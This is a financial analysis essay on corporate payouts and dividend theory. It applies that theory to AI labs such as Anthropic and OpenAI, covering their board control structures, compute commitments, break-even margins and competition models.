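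Despite the fall, total dividends from industrial companies rose over the same two decades, even after inflation, according to DeAngelo, DeAngelo and Skinner's *Are Dividends Disappearing?* (2004). Most of the companies that stopped paying dividends had paid very little, and the largest payers increased theirs by more than enough to make up for the loss.

DeAngelo, DeAngelo and Stulz (2006), in *Dividend Policy and the Earned/Contributed Capital Mix*, tested whether the source of a company's capital helps explain when it starts paying dividends. A young company's capital comes mostly from investors. As it matures, more comes from retained profits. The researchers found that a high proportion of American industrial companies paid dividends when most of their capital came from retained profits, and almost none did when most of it came from investors. This mix predicted dividends better than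 profitability or growth did. The share of companies whose past losses exceeded their past profits rose from 11.8% in 1978 to 50.2% in 2002.

Anthropic is far from the end of that range where companies pay investors. Its net losses from the start of 2024 to September 2026 total more than $150 billion, which would take over seven years to make up at a profit of $20 billion a year. The measure makes the business look less mature than it is, because most of those losses came from revaluing convertible notes and used no cash.

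According to an earlier version of the 2006 study, the 25 largest long-standing dividend payers of 2002 would have held $1.8 trillion in cash instead of $160 billion if they had never paid dividends. Managers of these mature companies would have controlled the extra money without having better projects to spend it on.

Counting only dividends now misses a large part of payouts, because companies also buy back their shares. Kahle and Stulz (2021), in *Why Are Corporate Payouts So High in the 2000s?*, found that American industrial companies paid out over three times as much a year after 2000, adjusted for inflation, as in the previous three decades. Profits had grown, but the larger cause was that companies paid out a higher proportion of them, much of it through buybacks. *Agency Cost of Free Cash Flow, Capital Allocation, and Payouts* (2025) finds that companies that have reached the stage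 of distributing cash dominate the stock market by both value and earnings. It also describes how buybacks have become a political issue. The United States has taxed them at 1% since 2023.

### Returns at companies that invest heavily

If managers often waste money on growth, shares in companies that invest heavily should later do badly. Titman, Wei and Xie (2004), in *Capital Investments and Stock Returns*, tested this on American shares between 1973 and 1996. They compared each company's capital spending, relative to sales, with its own average over the previous three years. Shares in the companies that had increased spending most returned about two percentage points a year less than shares in those that had cut it most, after adjusting for size and other characteristics. Consistent with Jensen's theory, the effect was stronger among companies with high cash flow and little debt, whose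 managers had the most freedom to spend, and it disappeared in the years when hostile takeovers were common.

Cooper, Gulen and Schill (2008), in *Asset Growth and the Cross-Section of Stock Returns*, used a broader measure, the growth of a company's total assets. They sorted American companies into ten groups by this measure each year between 1968 and 2003. Shares in the slowest-growing group returned about 20 percentage points a year more than those in the fastest-growing group when all companies had equal weight, and about 13 points more when larger companies had greater weight.

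Low returns after heavy investment don't necessarily mean that managers wasted money. A company with a project that returns 9% will reject it if investors require 10% but accept it if they require 8%. Companies therefore invest more when investors accept lower returns, and those investors then earn the lower returns they expected. Watanabe and colleagues (2013), in *The Asset Growth Effect*, found that the pattern was stronger in countries with more efficient share markets and had no clear link to how well the law protected investors. That is hard to explain if the main cause is managers misusing shareholders' money. But a 20-point gap is too large to come only from differences in required returns, so investors had probably also overpaid for fast-growing companies.

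Neither study provides much evidence about spending on AI models, because accounting rules treat most research as an expense, which keeps a lab's training costs out of both its capital spending and its assets. Jensen himself cited evidence from the SEC that share prices tended to rise when companies announced more research.

### Amazon's record

People who defend AI labs' losses often cite Amazon. In his 1997 letter to shareholders, Amazon's founder Jeff Bezos wrote that if the company had to choose between better-looking accounts and a higher present value of future cash flows, "we'll take the cash flows." He also promised to drop investments that did not earn acceptable returns. He was therefore describing the net present value rule, not asking shareholders to accept losses for their own sake.

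The figures below come from Amazon's annual reports and are in millions of dollars.

| Year | Revenue | Net profit | Free cash flow |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1999 | 1,640 | -720 | -378 |
| 2000 | 2,762 | -1,411 | -265 |
| 2001 | 3,122 | -567 | -170 |
| 2002 | 3,933 | -149 | +135 |
| 2003 | 5,264 | +35 | +346 |

Debt and a falling share price forced Amazon, the best-known example of a company with patient investors, to spend less. Amazon had no profits to retain in its first eight years. It spent investors' money, including more than $2 billion that it had borrowed by 2000, and paid well over $100 million a year in interest. Its shares fell by more than 80% in the year to early 2001. It cut 1,300 jobs that January and reduced its spending on equipment and buildings from $287 million in 1999 to $39 million in 2002, the year its free cash flow turned positive.

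Amazon lost about $3 billion in total before its first full-year profit. OpenAI's operating loss averaged $4.5 billion a month in the third quarter of 2026, though a dollar bought nearly twice as much in 2000 as in 2026. Amazon's customers paid within days and it paid its suppliers weeks later, so growth in sales brought in cash. AI labs mostly lack this advantage because they pay to train a model long before customers pay to use it.

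Amazon began retaining money in the strict sense after 2003. In several later years it made little profit or lost money, while its operations produced plenty of cash. In 2014 it lost $241 million but had free cash flow of nearly $2 billion. It kept the money and built warehouses and a cloud computing business, and Lee reports that by 2025 it was earning $77 billion a year. But Amazon built too much warehouse space during the pandemic. Its free cash flow fell to about -$12 billion in 2022, and it slowed its expansion and cut thousands of jobs.

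### MoviePass and the companies that failed

Mitch Lowe, who ran MoviePass, also compared his company with Amazon. In a 2018 interview that Lee quotes, he admitted that MoviePass was losing $21 million a month but said that Amazon had lost billions. Unlike Amazon, MoviePass sold below cost, charging $9.95 a month for up to one film a day. The service closed in 2019, and its parent company filed for bankruptcy the following January.

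Webvan, which delivered groceries ordered online, also failed, even though it charged more for its food than it paid for it. It had built large automated warehouses for more customers than it ever attracted. It lost $453 million on sales of $178 million in 2000 and went bankrupt in July 2001. Bezos told shareholders that Amazon had lost a significant amount of money on Pets.com and living.com, two online retailers that closed in 2000.

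Using Amazon as a precedent is an example of survivorship bias, the mistake of judging a strategy only by the companies that succeeded with it. Suppose 100 companies lose money for years to grow quickly, and five of them become very valuable. All five had early losses, but a company following the same strategy had only a 5% chance of becoming very valuable. Amazon's history shows that a company can recover from years of losses. To estimate how likely that is, an investor needs to count the failures too. Ritter's average returns for loss-making listings include the failures, and those averages are poor.

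### How the large technology companies began to pay

The table shows when four other technology companies first paid a regular dividend.

| Company | Listed | First regular dividend | Years between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 1986 | 2003 | 17 |
| Apple | 1980 | 1987 | 7 |
| Alphabet (as Google) | 2004 | 2024 | 20 |
| Meta (as Facebook) | 2012 | 2024 | 12 |

Microsoft had more than $40 billion in cash when it announced its first dividend, and in 2004 it paid a special dividend of about $32 billion. Apple stopped its dividend in the mid-1990s, when it was losing money, and restarted it in 2012 with nearly $100 billion in cash and investments. Alphabet and Meta had spent heavily on buybacks for years before their first dividends. By then, most of the capital at all four companies came from profits they had kept, which fits the pattern that DeAngelo, DeAngelo and Stulz found.

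Shareholders can push managers to pay out money sooner. In 2013 the hedge fund manager David Einhorn sued Apple over a shareholder vote and campaigned for the company to distribute more of its $137 billion. Apple then more than doubled its planned payouts, to $100 billion. Its shares carry one vote each, so its directors had reason to listen to shareholders. Founders control most of the votes at Alphabet and Meta, but both companies began paying dividends, so founder control does not rule out payouts.

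### Payouts when AI spending exceeds cash flow

By late 2026, spending on data centres had made free cash flow negative at two of these companies. Alphabet burned cash for the first time on record in the second quarter, according to Reuters' *Alphabet’s cash burn raises alarm for Big Tech as AI spending climbs* (2026). *Alphabet Stock Drops 12%. Can Its Dividend Survive the AI Spending Boom?* (Lange, 2026) compares the third-quarter figures, shown here in billions of dollars. Alphabet's payout is its second-quarter dividend, and Microsoft's includes buybacks.

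| | Operating cash flow | Capital spending | Free cash flow | Payouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet | 42.3 | 51.4 | -9.1 | about 2.7 |
| Meta | 32.8 | 34.9 | -2.1 | 1.4 |
| Microsoft | 58.0 | 39.4 | +18.6 | 10.2 |

Alphabet spent $45.7 billion on buybacks in 2025 and then suspended them, but it raised its dividend by 5%. Meta kept its dividend and reported no buybacks. Both companies' behaviour matches what executives told Brav and colleagues.

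Alphabet had already spent more than its entire operating cash flow on equipment, although Lange describes its dividend as fully covered by that cash flow. It raised $28.7 billion from bonds and $12.4 billion from new shares in the third quarter, so in effect new investors and lenders paid for the dividend. In June it had increased a planned share sale from $80 billion to $84.75 billion, according to PYMNTS's *Alphabet Increases Record-Breaking Stock Offering to Feed AI Demand* (2026). Paying a dividend while selling shares incurs tax and fees, though the $2.7 billion dividend is small beside Alphabet's other spending.

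These companies have moved from Jensen's dangerous group, with large cash flows and little need for outside money, towards the group that investors can discipline. Alphabet's shares fell by about 12% on the day after its third-quarter results. Meta's fell by 7% after its own, which Phillips (2026), in *Meta joins Big Tech's negative free cash flow club*, takes as a sign that investors are worried about the spending. The evidence on whether the spending is wasteful is mixed. Quarterly operating profit at Alphabet's cloud business rose from $3.6 billion to $11.1 billion in a year, an annualised increase of about $30 billion. That is about 20% of Alphabet's capital spending over the same period, which totalled roughly $150 billion if it rose steadily. This would be a good return if it lasted, but some of the equipment serves Google's own products, and some of the profit came from earlier investment.

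Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said that its investments are "paying off" and its core business is strong (Meta, 2026). A strong core business is evidence of a high average return, but the oil companies had a strong core business too. Meta gets nearly all of its revenue from advertising, so outsiders can't easily tell how much AI spending has added. It plans to create a class of non-voting shares in January 2027 to help pay for investment, acquisitions and staff, according to Xinhua's *Meta's Q3 revenue rises 26 pct, operating profit falls 37 pct* (2026). Zuckerberg can then raise money from investors without giving them votes.

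### Whether a court can order a dividend

American courts rarely force a company to pay dividends. The famous exception is *Dodge v. Ford Motor Company*, which the Michigan Supreme Court decided in 1919. Ford had paid large special dividends for years. In 1916 Henry Ford announced that he would stop them, cut the price of cars and build a huge new plant. The company had more than $50 million in cash and bonds. The Dodge brothers, who owned a tenth of its shares and were building a rival car business, sued.

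The court held that a business exists "primarily for the profit of the stockholders" and ordered Ford to pay a dividend of about $19 million from cash it didn't need for its plans. But it left those plans to the directors and refused to stop the new plant, because judges are not business experts. Shareholders would therefore find it much harder to win a similar case against a lab whose plans could use all its cash.

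Henry Ford had also hurt his own case by saying that the company had made too much money and should share it with the public. By contrast, a court has little reason to interfere when a board says it is keeping cash to increase the company's long-term value.

Delaware courts generally let the board decide on dividends unless shareholders can show fraud or a gross abuse of discretion. The same rule protects boards that pay large dividends. In *Sinclair Oil v. Levien* (1971), a subsidiary had paid out $108 million over seven years, $38 million more than it earned. The Delaware Supreme Court let the dividends stand, largely because every shareholder had received a proportionate share.

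Directors of a public benefit corporation have even more freedom, because shareholders' financial interests are only one of the things they have to balance. Delaware law protects their balancing decisions if they are informed, have no personal interest in the outcome and do not reach a decision that no sensible person would approve, so lawsuits over this balance are hard to win. Shareholders of a listed company can easily qualify to sue, because together they need to own only 2% of its shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. At Anthropic's offering price of $83, about 24,100 shares would be enough. Customers and members of the public cannot bring such a case.

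A wish like Henry Ford's to share the company's success with the public might therefore be a lawful reason for Anthropic to withhold a dividend. *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that the company has already pledged at least 5% of its stock to a public benefit fund. At the $1.5 trillion valuation, 5% is worth about $75 billion.

### Who controls Anthropic's board

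Courts rarely interfere with dividend decisions, so whoever chooses the directors has the power to order a dividend. Anthropic has separated that power from ownership by creating several classes of shares, described in its prospectus.

| Class | Holder | Vote | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, staff and others | 49.9% of general votes, shared among all holders | Yes |
| N | Mainly business partners, including Amazon and Google | None on general matters | Yes |
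| F (one share) | A company owned by the seven co-founders | 50.1% of general votes | No |
| T (one share) | Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects a majority of the board | No |
| E | Staff other than the founders | Certain limited matters | No |

The general vote elects three of the seven directors, and the founders can fill all three seats even if every other voter disagrees. The trust elects another three and nominates the seventh, but Ortutay reports that the board's nominating committee, which the founders are expected to control, must consent before that director can join or leave. If the founders' and the trust's directors disagreed about a dividend, the seventh director would decide.

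The trust has five trustee seats, one of which was vacant when Anthropic filed its final prospectus. Zinner reports that existing trustees appoint new ones by majority vote, for one-year terms that they can renew without limit. The trust receives nothing from its share if Anthropic pays a dividend, and Anthropic calls the trustees "financially disinterested", so they have no personal reason to demand payouts or to prefer growth.

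Large outside shareholders such as Amazon and Google have little formal power over Anthropic, because their class of shares carries no vote for directors. Suppliers have contractual rights, for example over when Anthropic can draw financing, but Zinner finds no evidence that any supplier has used them to pressure the company.

Anthropic is also a "controlled company" under Nasdaq rules, so it does not need a majority of independent directors. A hedge fund that wanted Anthropic to distribute its cash could campaign as Einhorn did at Apple, but it could not threaten to replace the board. Hostile takeovers pushed some oil companies to return money, but a hostile takeover of Anthropic would be practically impossible without the founders' agreement.

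### Protection for a purpose or for waste

Supporters of this structure argue that shareholders might force a lab to give up its purpose for profit. For example, Anthropic might need to delay a model it considered unsafe, and shareholders who could remove the directors might not let it. Stavros Gadinis, a Berkeley law professor whom Ortutay interviewed, points to Twitter, whose directors could hardly refuse Elon Musk's high offer in 2022, even if they had thought he was the wrong owner for a public forum. The directors of a public benefit corporation could have considered more than the price.

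Protecting managers from shareholders can also help a company make long-term investments that shareholders would wrongly cut short. Bezos owned roughly two-fifths of Amazon after it went public, so other shareholders would have found it difficult to remove him while the shares were falling.

Kedrosky replies that such arrangements seem like a great idea in good times and become disastrous when unhappy shareholders want change. Research on companies with unequal voting rights gives this view some support. *Agency Problems at Dual-Class Companies* (Masulis, Wang and Xie, 2009) compared American companies by how far insiders' share of the votes exceeded their share of the profits. Where the gap was wider, outside shareholders valued each dollar of the company's cash less, their acquisitions more often destroyed value, and capital spending added less to the share price. These findings are close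 to what Jensen's theory predicts.

Bezos's votes came from shares that lost value when Amazon did, whereas the deciding votes at Anthropic come from a share with no claim on profits. The founders also own ordinary shares, so waste would cost them money, but they have committed to giving away 80% of their wealth. They could sell or donate all their ordinary shares without reducing the 50.1% of votes.

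The trust could restrain the founders, but perhaps only partly. Gadinis notes that it cannot make everyday decisions and may not be able to remove a majority of the directors. As Mowshowitz reads the prospectus, the founders can overrule the trust if employees agree, and he expects the trust to run Anthropic only once enough founders have left. He also thinks the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. If he is right, it may be better able to challenge wasteful spending than unsafe models.

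A company can protect its purpose without giving managers unlimited control over cash. Founders or a trust could decide which models are safe to release, while ordinary shareholders vote on what to do with reserves above an agreed level. Setting that level would be difficult, because directors could say that any amount of computing might be needed for safety research. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, doubts that people in Silicon Valley would even ask the right questions about how to measure public benefit. A company's accounts would not show whether an expensive project that earns nothing was a sacrifice for the public's benefit or a bad investment.

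Anthropic's public shareholders can still sell their shares or refuse to buy new ones. Selling lowers the share price, which makes staff pay and future fundraising more expensive. Refusing to buy has no effect until Anthropic needs more money, and investors gave it enough in November 2026 to delay that need.

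## What would let an AI lab produce cash for its owners

An AI lab could keep paying shareholders only if its revenue covered the cost of both serving its customers and keeping them. To keep customers, a lab must keep training models, and outsiders don't know how much of its research spending that requires.

### Upkeep and growth

Maintenance spending keeps a company's revenue steady, and growth spending raises it. A company that stops spending on growth can give its owners whatever revenue remains after maintenance spending.

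The invented lab with revenue of 100 spends 50 on serving customers, 15 on staff and sales, and 45 on research, so it has an operating loss of 10. Suppose it cuts all the research aimed at growth but continues the research it needs to keep its customers.

| Research needed to keep customers | Research aimed at growth | Operating profit after the cut |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 30 | +20 |
| 35 | 10 | 0 |
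| 45 | 0 | -10 |

In the last row, the lab would lose money even if it gave up on growth. Its accounts would look the same in all three cases before the cut, because accountants don't separate the two kinds of research. One new model often both replaces a product that customers were about to abandon and attracts new customers. A lab could find out which row it was in by stopping some of its research, but it might not win back the customers it lost.

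Much of Anthropic's revenue comes under contracts that let customers cut their usage or leave with little or no notice, Kahn (2026) reports in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*. In June 2026 customers had contracted to buy about $10.8 billion of future service, less than two months of revenue at the third-quarter rate. Existing customers were spending about nine times as much as a year earlier, according to figures in Rijo's report. But Anthropic kept releasing better models that year, so the increase is weak evidence that customers would stay if Anthropic stopped improving its models.

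### Whether labs are already profitable

Some people argue that labs are already profitable in the sense that matters, because customers pay more for each request than it costs to serve. If investors stopped funding AI, labs could cut their research and keep selling their existing models.

Dwarkesh Patel raised the usual objection with Amodei, that a lab would soon lose its customers if it stopped training. If the lab's sales halved every quarter, its total future gross profit would equal only two quarters' worth at the current rate.

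The reply is right about one lab stopping its research alone, but all the labs would have more cash if they stopped together. If they did and customers stayed where they were, the invented lab would make a profit of 35 a year. If it stopped alone and its revenue fell to 20, it would spend 10 on serving the remaining customers and 15 on staff and sales, and lose 5. Each lab therefore has a reason to keep training while the others do.

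A collapse in funding wouldn't stop all AI developers at once. Google can pay for its models from advertising profits, and developers of open-weight models would keep catching up with the labs' products. People would probably still be able to buy AI services, but that would do little for shareholders of a lab that needs outside money.

### Competition between a few labs

Amodei expects the leading labs to make money because there will be only a few of them. He compares AI with cloud computing, which has three or four large providers because a newcomer needs enormous amounts of capital and skill. He describes the likely outcome as a Cournot equilibrium, in which each company chooses how much to sell, taking its rivals' sales as given. When there are only a few companies, each one sells a little less to keep the price up, and the price stays above the cost of serving customers.

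Suppose customers buy 100 - P units at a price of P, and each unit costs 40 to serve. With n identical labs, the price settles at 40 + 60/(n + 1), and each lab earns a gross profit of 3,600/(n + 1)². The last column subtracts each lab's research cost of 200.

| Labs | Price | Gross profit each | Profit after research |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 60 | 400 | +200 |
| 3 | 55 | 225 | +25 |
| 4 | 52 | 144 | -56 |

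Three labs can make a small profit. If a fourth entered, all four would lose money, so it has a good reason to stay out.

This result depends on research costing a fixed 200. Dwarkesh Patel objected that three leading labs already existed and were not making a profit. Amodei again answered that training budgets would stop growing so quickly, but he needs to explain why they would.

#### Sutton's theory

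The economist John Sutton explained in *Sunk Costs and Market Structure* (1991) why spending of this kind may not level off. Some fixed costs come with the technology, such as the price of the smallest efficient factory. Companies choose others, such as advertising and research, to make customers prefer their product. When the market grows, the same share of customers brings in more money, so each company has a reason to spend more on quality. Its rivals have to match that spending or lose customers.

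In the example, suppose the number of customers doubles. Three labs would now earn a gross profit of 450 each. If research still cost 200, new labs would enter until there were five, each earning 200 and spending all of it on research. But if customers strongly prefer the best model, the three existing labs may raise their research budgets towards 450. A fourth lab would then earn a gross profit of only 288, far too little to pay for competitive research. The market would still have only three labs, but they would have almost nothing left for their owners.

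Sutton tested the theory on 20 food and drink industries in six countries. In industries where advertising mattered little, larger national markets tended to support more companies of similar size. Where advertising mattered a lot, a few companies kept a large share of the market however big it became.

Under this theory, a market may have only a few labs because each one has to spend so much. Those labs won't necessarily make much money, even with few competitors.

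The theory applies best when better quality comes mainly from fixed costs and most customers agree on which product is better. AI fits the first condition fairly well, although larger models also cost more to run. The second is more doubtful, because Amodei says models differ in style and even in which kinds of coding they do well, so a lab might keep many of its customers without having the best model overall. If he is right, outspending a rival wins fewer of its customers, and labs have less reason to keep raising their budgets. But Anthropic's newest models bring in most of its revenue, which suggests many customers move to better models when they can.

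### How much research a lab can afford

Suppose a lab's compute budget has stopped growing and compute is its only cost. It spends C on compute and uses a share s of it to serve customers. If its gross margin on inference is q, then

revenue = sC / (1 - q)

The lab breaks even when revenue equals C, which happens when s = 1 - q. It can then spend the remaining share of its compute, q, on research.

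| Gross margin on inference | Revenue per $1 of inference | Compute that must serve customers | Compute left for research |
|---|---|---|---|
| 33% | $1.49 | 67% | 33% |
| 50% | $2.00 | 50% | 50% |
| 77% | $4.35 | 23% | 77% |

OpenAI's gross margin in 2025 was about 33%, so it needed to use at least two-thirds of its compute to serve customers for its revenue to cover its compute spending. Sevilla and colleagues estimate that it spent about $8.8 billion on inference and $8.3 billion on research compute, so only about half served customers. OpenAI therefore spent about $4 billion more on compute than it earned in revenue.

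Growth makes the condition harder to meet. Suppose a lab uses as much compute for research this year as it will need to serve customers next year. If its sales are flat, half its compute goes to research, and it needs a 50% margin to break even. If it expects to serve three times as many requests next year, three-quarters of its compute goes to research, and it needs a 75% margin. This is another form of the earlier condition that a lab loses cash when its training budget grows faster than the income from its models can cover.

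#### Staff costs and price cuts

Labs also pay for staff, sales and administration. If these costs take a share o of revenue, a lab can spend only q - o of its revenue on research. The table starts with revenue of 100 and a gross margin of 50%, then shows the effect of adding other costs of 20 and cutting prices while usage stays the same.

| | Revenue | Inference | Other costs | Left for research and owners |
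|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute only | 100 | 50 | 0 | 50 |
| With other costs | 100 | 50 | 20 | 30 |
| Prices fall by 10% | 90 | 50 | 20 | 20 |
| Prices fall by 20% | 80 | 50 | 20 | 10 |
| Prices fall by 30% | 70 | 50 | 20 | 0 |

After a 20% price cut, customers would have to use the models about two-thirds more to bring the last column back to 30, even if other costs didn't rise. A lab could also recover by making inference cheaper, but if its rivals do the same, they can cut their prices again.

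In Anthropic's third quarter, compute took 58 cents of each dollar of revenue, according to *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026). Other costs took about 27 cents, leaving an adjusted margin of 15% before share-based pay and donations.

If half of Anthropic's compute went to research and it could stop all that research without losing any customers, it would keep about 44 cents of each dollar of revenue, or $30 billion a year. If research took three-quarters of the compute, it would keep about $40 billion. To justify its listing price, it would need to pay out about $90 billion in the first year, even if payouts started immediately. Cutting research alone therefore isn't enough, and Anthropic has to become much larger first.

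Kahn's report suggests that research takes most of Anthropic's compute. It puts the cost of serving customers at $2.4 billion in the first half of 2026, which would mean a gross margin of about 85%, and research compute at $9.7 billion. *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026) gives a lower figure, $8.9 billion, for all compute and infrastructure. Kahn's figure may include researchers' pay. Until the labs publish a clearer breakdown of their costs, outsiders can only estimate how much cash the labs would have without research.

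### What Anthropic has promised to pay

A lab that decided to spend less would still have to honour its contracts. In November 2026 Anthropic raised its total commitments from $895.4 billion to $900.9 billion, about 13 times its annualised third-quarter revenue. The schedule of commitments comes from EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026).

| Period | Amount due | Average per year |
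|---|---|---|
| October 2026 to September 2027 | $70.7bn | $71bn |
| October 2027 to December 2030 | $380.9bn | $117bn |
| 2031 to 2045 | $449.3bn | $30bn |

Payments probably won't be this even. Global Data Center Hub points out that Anthropic's equipment leases from the chip company Broadcom last five years, while some of its contracts for power and data centres last 20. Anthropic could replace its chips three times and still be paying under the same power contract. Some of these contracts also pass on the full cost of fuel, without a cap.

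Earlier reports gave much lower totals because the first version of the prospectus left the overall figure blank. Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, counted between $542 billion and $567 billion, and Kahn counted up to $750 billion.

#### What Anthropic can cancel

*Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026) gives the terms of the largest cloud contracts. The table uses the higher figure for Google that Rijo found in the November filing.

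| Supplier | Amount | Until | How Anthropic can leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | $121.3bn | 2033 | If Google seriously breaches the contract and doesn't fix it |
| Amazon | $110.0bn | 2036 | If Amazon does the same |
| Microsoft | at least $44.9bn | 2033 | If Microsoft does the same, or for capacity it never delivers |
| SpaceXAI | up to $120.5bn | 2029 | On 90 days' notice, after first periods ending in early 2027 |

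The first three contracts set a minimum that Anthropic owes even if it uses less. The contract with SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, is much easier to leave. At full delivery it will cost about $3.1 billion a month, or $37 billion a year, so cancelling it would save the equivalent of more than half of Anthropic's annualised third-quarter revenue. But SpaceXAI can cancel too, and if either company did, Anthropic would lose computers that it may be using to serve customers.

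Cape Fear Advisors found that $213.8 billion of the $895.4 billion could be cancelled or depended on conditions, such as a supplier's ability to borrow money or get permits. The remaining $682 billion is about ten times annualised revenue. Only about $4.3 billion of that $213.8 billion falls due before October 2027, so these terms would give Anthropic very little relief if sales fell in the coming year.

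Under a plan it calls Anthropic Direct, Anthropic secures data centre buildings early but delays ordering most of the chips, which are the larger expense, until it knows more about demand. This makes it cheaper to change its plans, which is also why a company may do better to wait a year before investing.

#### If revenue stops growing

The next table shows how much cash Anthropic would have left in the year to September 2027. The first column assumes that revenue stays at its third-quarter level. The other two use forecasts by Cape Fear Advisors, one in which growth slows sharply and one in which revenue keeps rising by 47% a quarter. Other cash costs stay at 27% of revenue.

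| Billions of dollars | No growth | Slower growth | Third-quarter pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 68 | 82 | 194 |
| Commitments due | -71 | -71 | -71 |
| Other costs | -18 | -22 | -52 |
| Left over | -21 | -11 | +71 |

The last column is too favourable, because serving so many customers would take more compute than Anthropic has booked, and it would pay extra to get that compute at short notice. The same contracts could still leave it with a large surplus or a moderate loss, depending almost entirely on sales.

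Anthropic could easily pay for one bad year from its reserves of about $250 billion, but a longer stall would be dangerous. If revenue stayed flat until the end of 2030, other costs at their present level would use up about $77 billion of the roughly $90 billion left after paying for compute. If revenue were 20% lower throughout, Anthropic would run about $46 billion short.

To meet its commitments from October 2027 to the end of 2030 out of revenue alone, Anthropic would need to average about $160 billion a year in revenue, or 2.4 times its third-quarter rate. That is plausible, since its quarterly revenue more than tripled between the first and third quarters of 2026. But Anthropic has, in effect, already committed much of its revenue growth for the next few years.

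### When a lab misjudges demand

Labs reserve compute before they know how much they will sell, so Amodei thinks a lab makes a profit when it underestimates demand and a loss when it overestimates it. He therefore rejects the usual picture in which a young company invests for years and then stays profitable. A lab could make a profit one year and a loss the next, even if it runs its business equally well in both.

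A lab's gross margin determines how large a mistake it can survive. Suppose a lab plans to use half its compute for customers and has no other costs. If its gross margin is q, demand can fall short of the plan by a fraction 2q - 1 before the lab makes a loss. That is 54% with a margin of 77%, and a third with a margin of two-thirds, as in Amodei's example of a lab that commits to $100 billion of compute. With a margin of 50%, any shortfall causes a loss. Sources' *Anthropic's AI bubble 'YOLO' warning* reports that Amodei said in December 2025 that his margins determined how much of a buffer he had.

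The danger of buying too much compute increases with the growth rate a lab plans for. Amodei told Patel that if Anthropic's revenue kept rising tenfold a year, it might reach $1 trillion at the end of 2027. He said the company would go bankrupt if he bought $1 trillion a year of compute on that assumption and revenue came to $800 billion. He wanted enough compute for Anthropic to do well, but not so much that it would fail in a 10th percentile scenario, where only a tenth of possible outcomes are worse.

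So far Anthropic has underestimated demand. In December 2025 Amodei didn't know whether its annualised revenue would reach $20 billion or $50 billion in 2026, and by October it was $80 billion. That underestimate helps explain why the company had positive cash flow so soon, which fits his theory. The early cash flow is weaker evidence that the company could make steady profits if it predicted demand correctly.

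There were also warnings that demand might slow. In June, Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026) described companies' growing alarm at their AI bills. It cited a survey by the consultancy Bain of nearly 1,000 companies, 40% of which said AI had cut their costs by less than 10%. Even so, Anthropic's revenue rose by 47% the following quarter, so its customers as a group were still spending more.

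Anthropic is trying to reduce the risk by offering businesses cheaper tokens if they sign multi-year contracts they can't cancel. These contracts bring its customers' obligations closer to its own, but the discount lowers the margin on each sale.

### How the break-even dates have moved

In late 2025 Anthropic expected to break even in 2028, two years before OpenAI, according to projections for investors that Fortune reported. But in the first half of 2026 Anthropic had positive free cash flow and its first quarterly operating profit.

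OpenAI has raised its forecasts of how much cash it will use. One set of projections put the figure for 2028 at $11 billion, and a later set put it at $47 billion. In February 2026, The Information reported that OpenAI had raised its forecasts again, from $17 billion to $25 billion for 2026 and from $35 billion to $57 billion for 2027. The company still expected positive cash flow in 2030.

Even the newer figure for 2026 may be too low. OpenAI's adjusted operating losses came to $21 billion in the second and third quarters alone, although an operating loss isn't the same as cash used. Outside forecasts were no more reliable. In *Anthropic & OpenAI will have most of the world’s compute by 2028*, Dylan Patel, founder of the research firm SemiAnalysis, said people believed OpenAI might start making a profit during the third quarter. A later leak showed an adjusted loss of $10.9 billion for that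 quarter.

A higher forecast for cash use isn't always bad for owners, because the lab may have found more projects worth paying for. Still, OpenAI's repeated revisions to its forecasts are a good reason to doubt any particular date for positive cash flow.

#### HSBC's estimate

In November 2025 the bank HSBC estimated that OpenAI would be $207 billion short of the money it needed by 2030. HSBC assumed that OpenAI would spend about $792 billion on compute between late 2025 and 2030. It also assumed that about 3 billion people would use OpenAI's products by then, and that the share who paid would double from 5% to 10%.

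The result is very sensitive to these assumptions. The shortfall would disappear if OpenAI spent about 26% less on compute and nothing else changed. It would grow if fewer people paid or competition pushed prices down.

HSBC's estimate of a $207 billion shortfall is no longer a good measure of how much money OpenAI needs. OpenAI raised $122 billion in March 2026, almost 60% of the shortfall, though some of this may overlap with money from suppliers that HSBC had already counted. Its revenue and losses have both grown since then. The estimate still shows that signed contracts can require far more money than a lab has.

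### What could slow the spending

**Capital.** Dylan Patel expects companies to invest about $2 trillion in data centres, chips and related equipment in 2027, several times the labs' revenue. The rest has to come from lenders, shareholders and the profits of other companies. The strongest labs don't seem short of money. CBS News reports that Anthropic's share sale beat the $75 billion record SpaceX had set five months earlier. The labs' suppliers may run into trouble first. Cape Fear Advisors quotes an October post in which Musk said debt markets had almost closed to companies that relied on AI data centres for revenue. Musk's company competes with these suppliers, but Anthropic's filing also warns that some of its suppliers depend on borrowed money and may fail to deliver.

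**Power and chips.** In Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky*, Rolfes distinguishes between computing capacity Anthropic has under contract and capacity that has power and permits and is already running. Local opposition or a slow grid connection can delay the second kind. Chip production is also limited. Dylan Patel expects the Dutch company ASML to make about 100 of its most advanced chip-printing machines a year by 2030, partly because their mirrors take so long to produce.

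Shortages limit how much compute a lab can buy and may also raise the price. Dylan Patel puts the cost of compute at $10 million to $15 million a year per megawatt of capacity, and says Anthropic has earned as much as $50 million in revenue from a megawatt used for inference. If Anthropic's revenue per megawatt stayed at $50 million, higher compute prices would quickly reduce its margin.

| Yearly cost per megawatt | Gross margin | Compute that must serve customers |
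|---|---|---|
| $12.5m | 75% | 25% |
| $25m | 50% | 50% |
| $40m | 20% | 80% |

If a shortage raised the price of compute, the money that a lab didn't spend on additional compute would go to its suppliers through higher prices. A lab that had signed long contracts at the old price would be better off, so Anthropic's commitments could become valuable, even though they would be a burden if demand fell.

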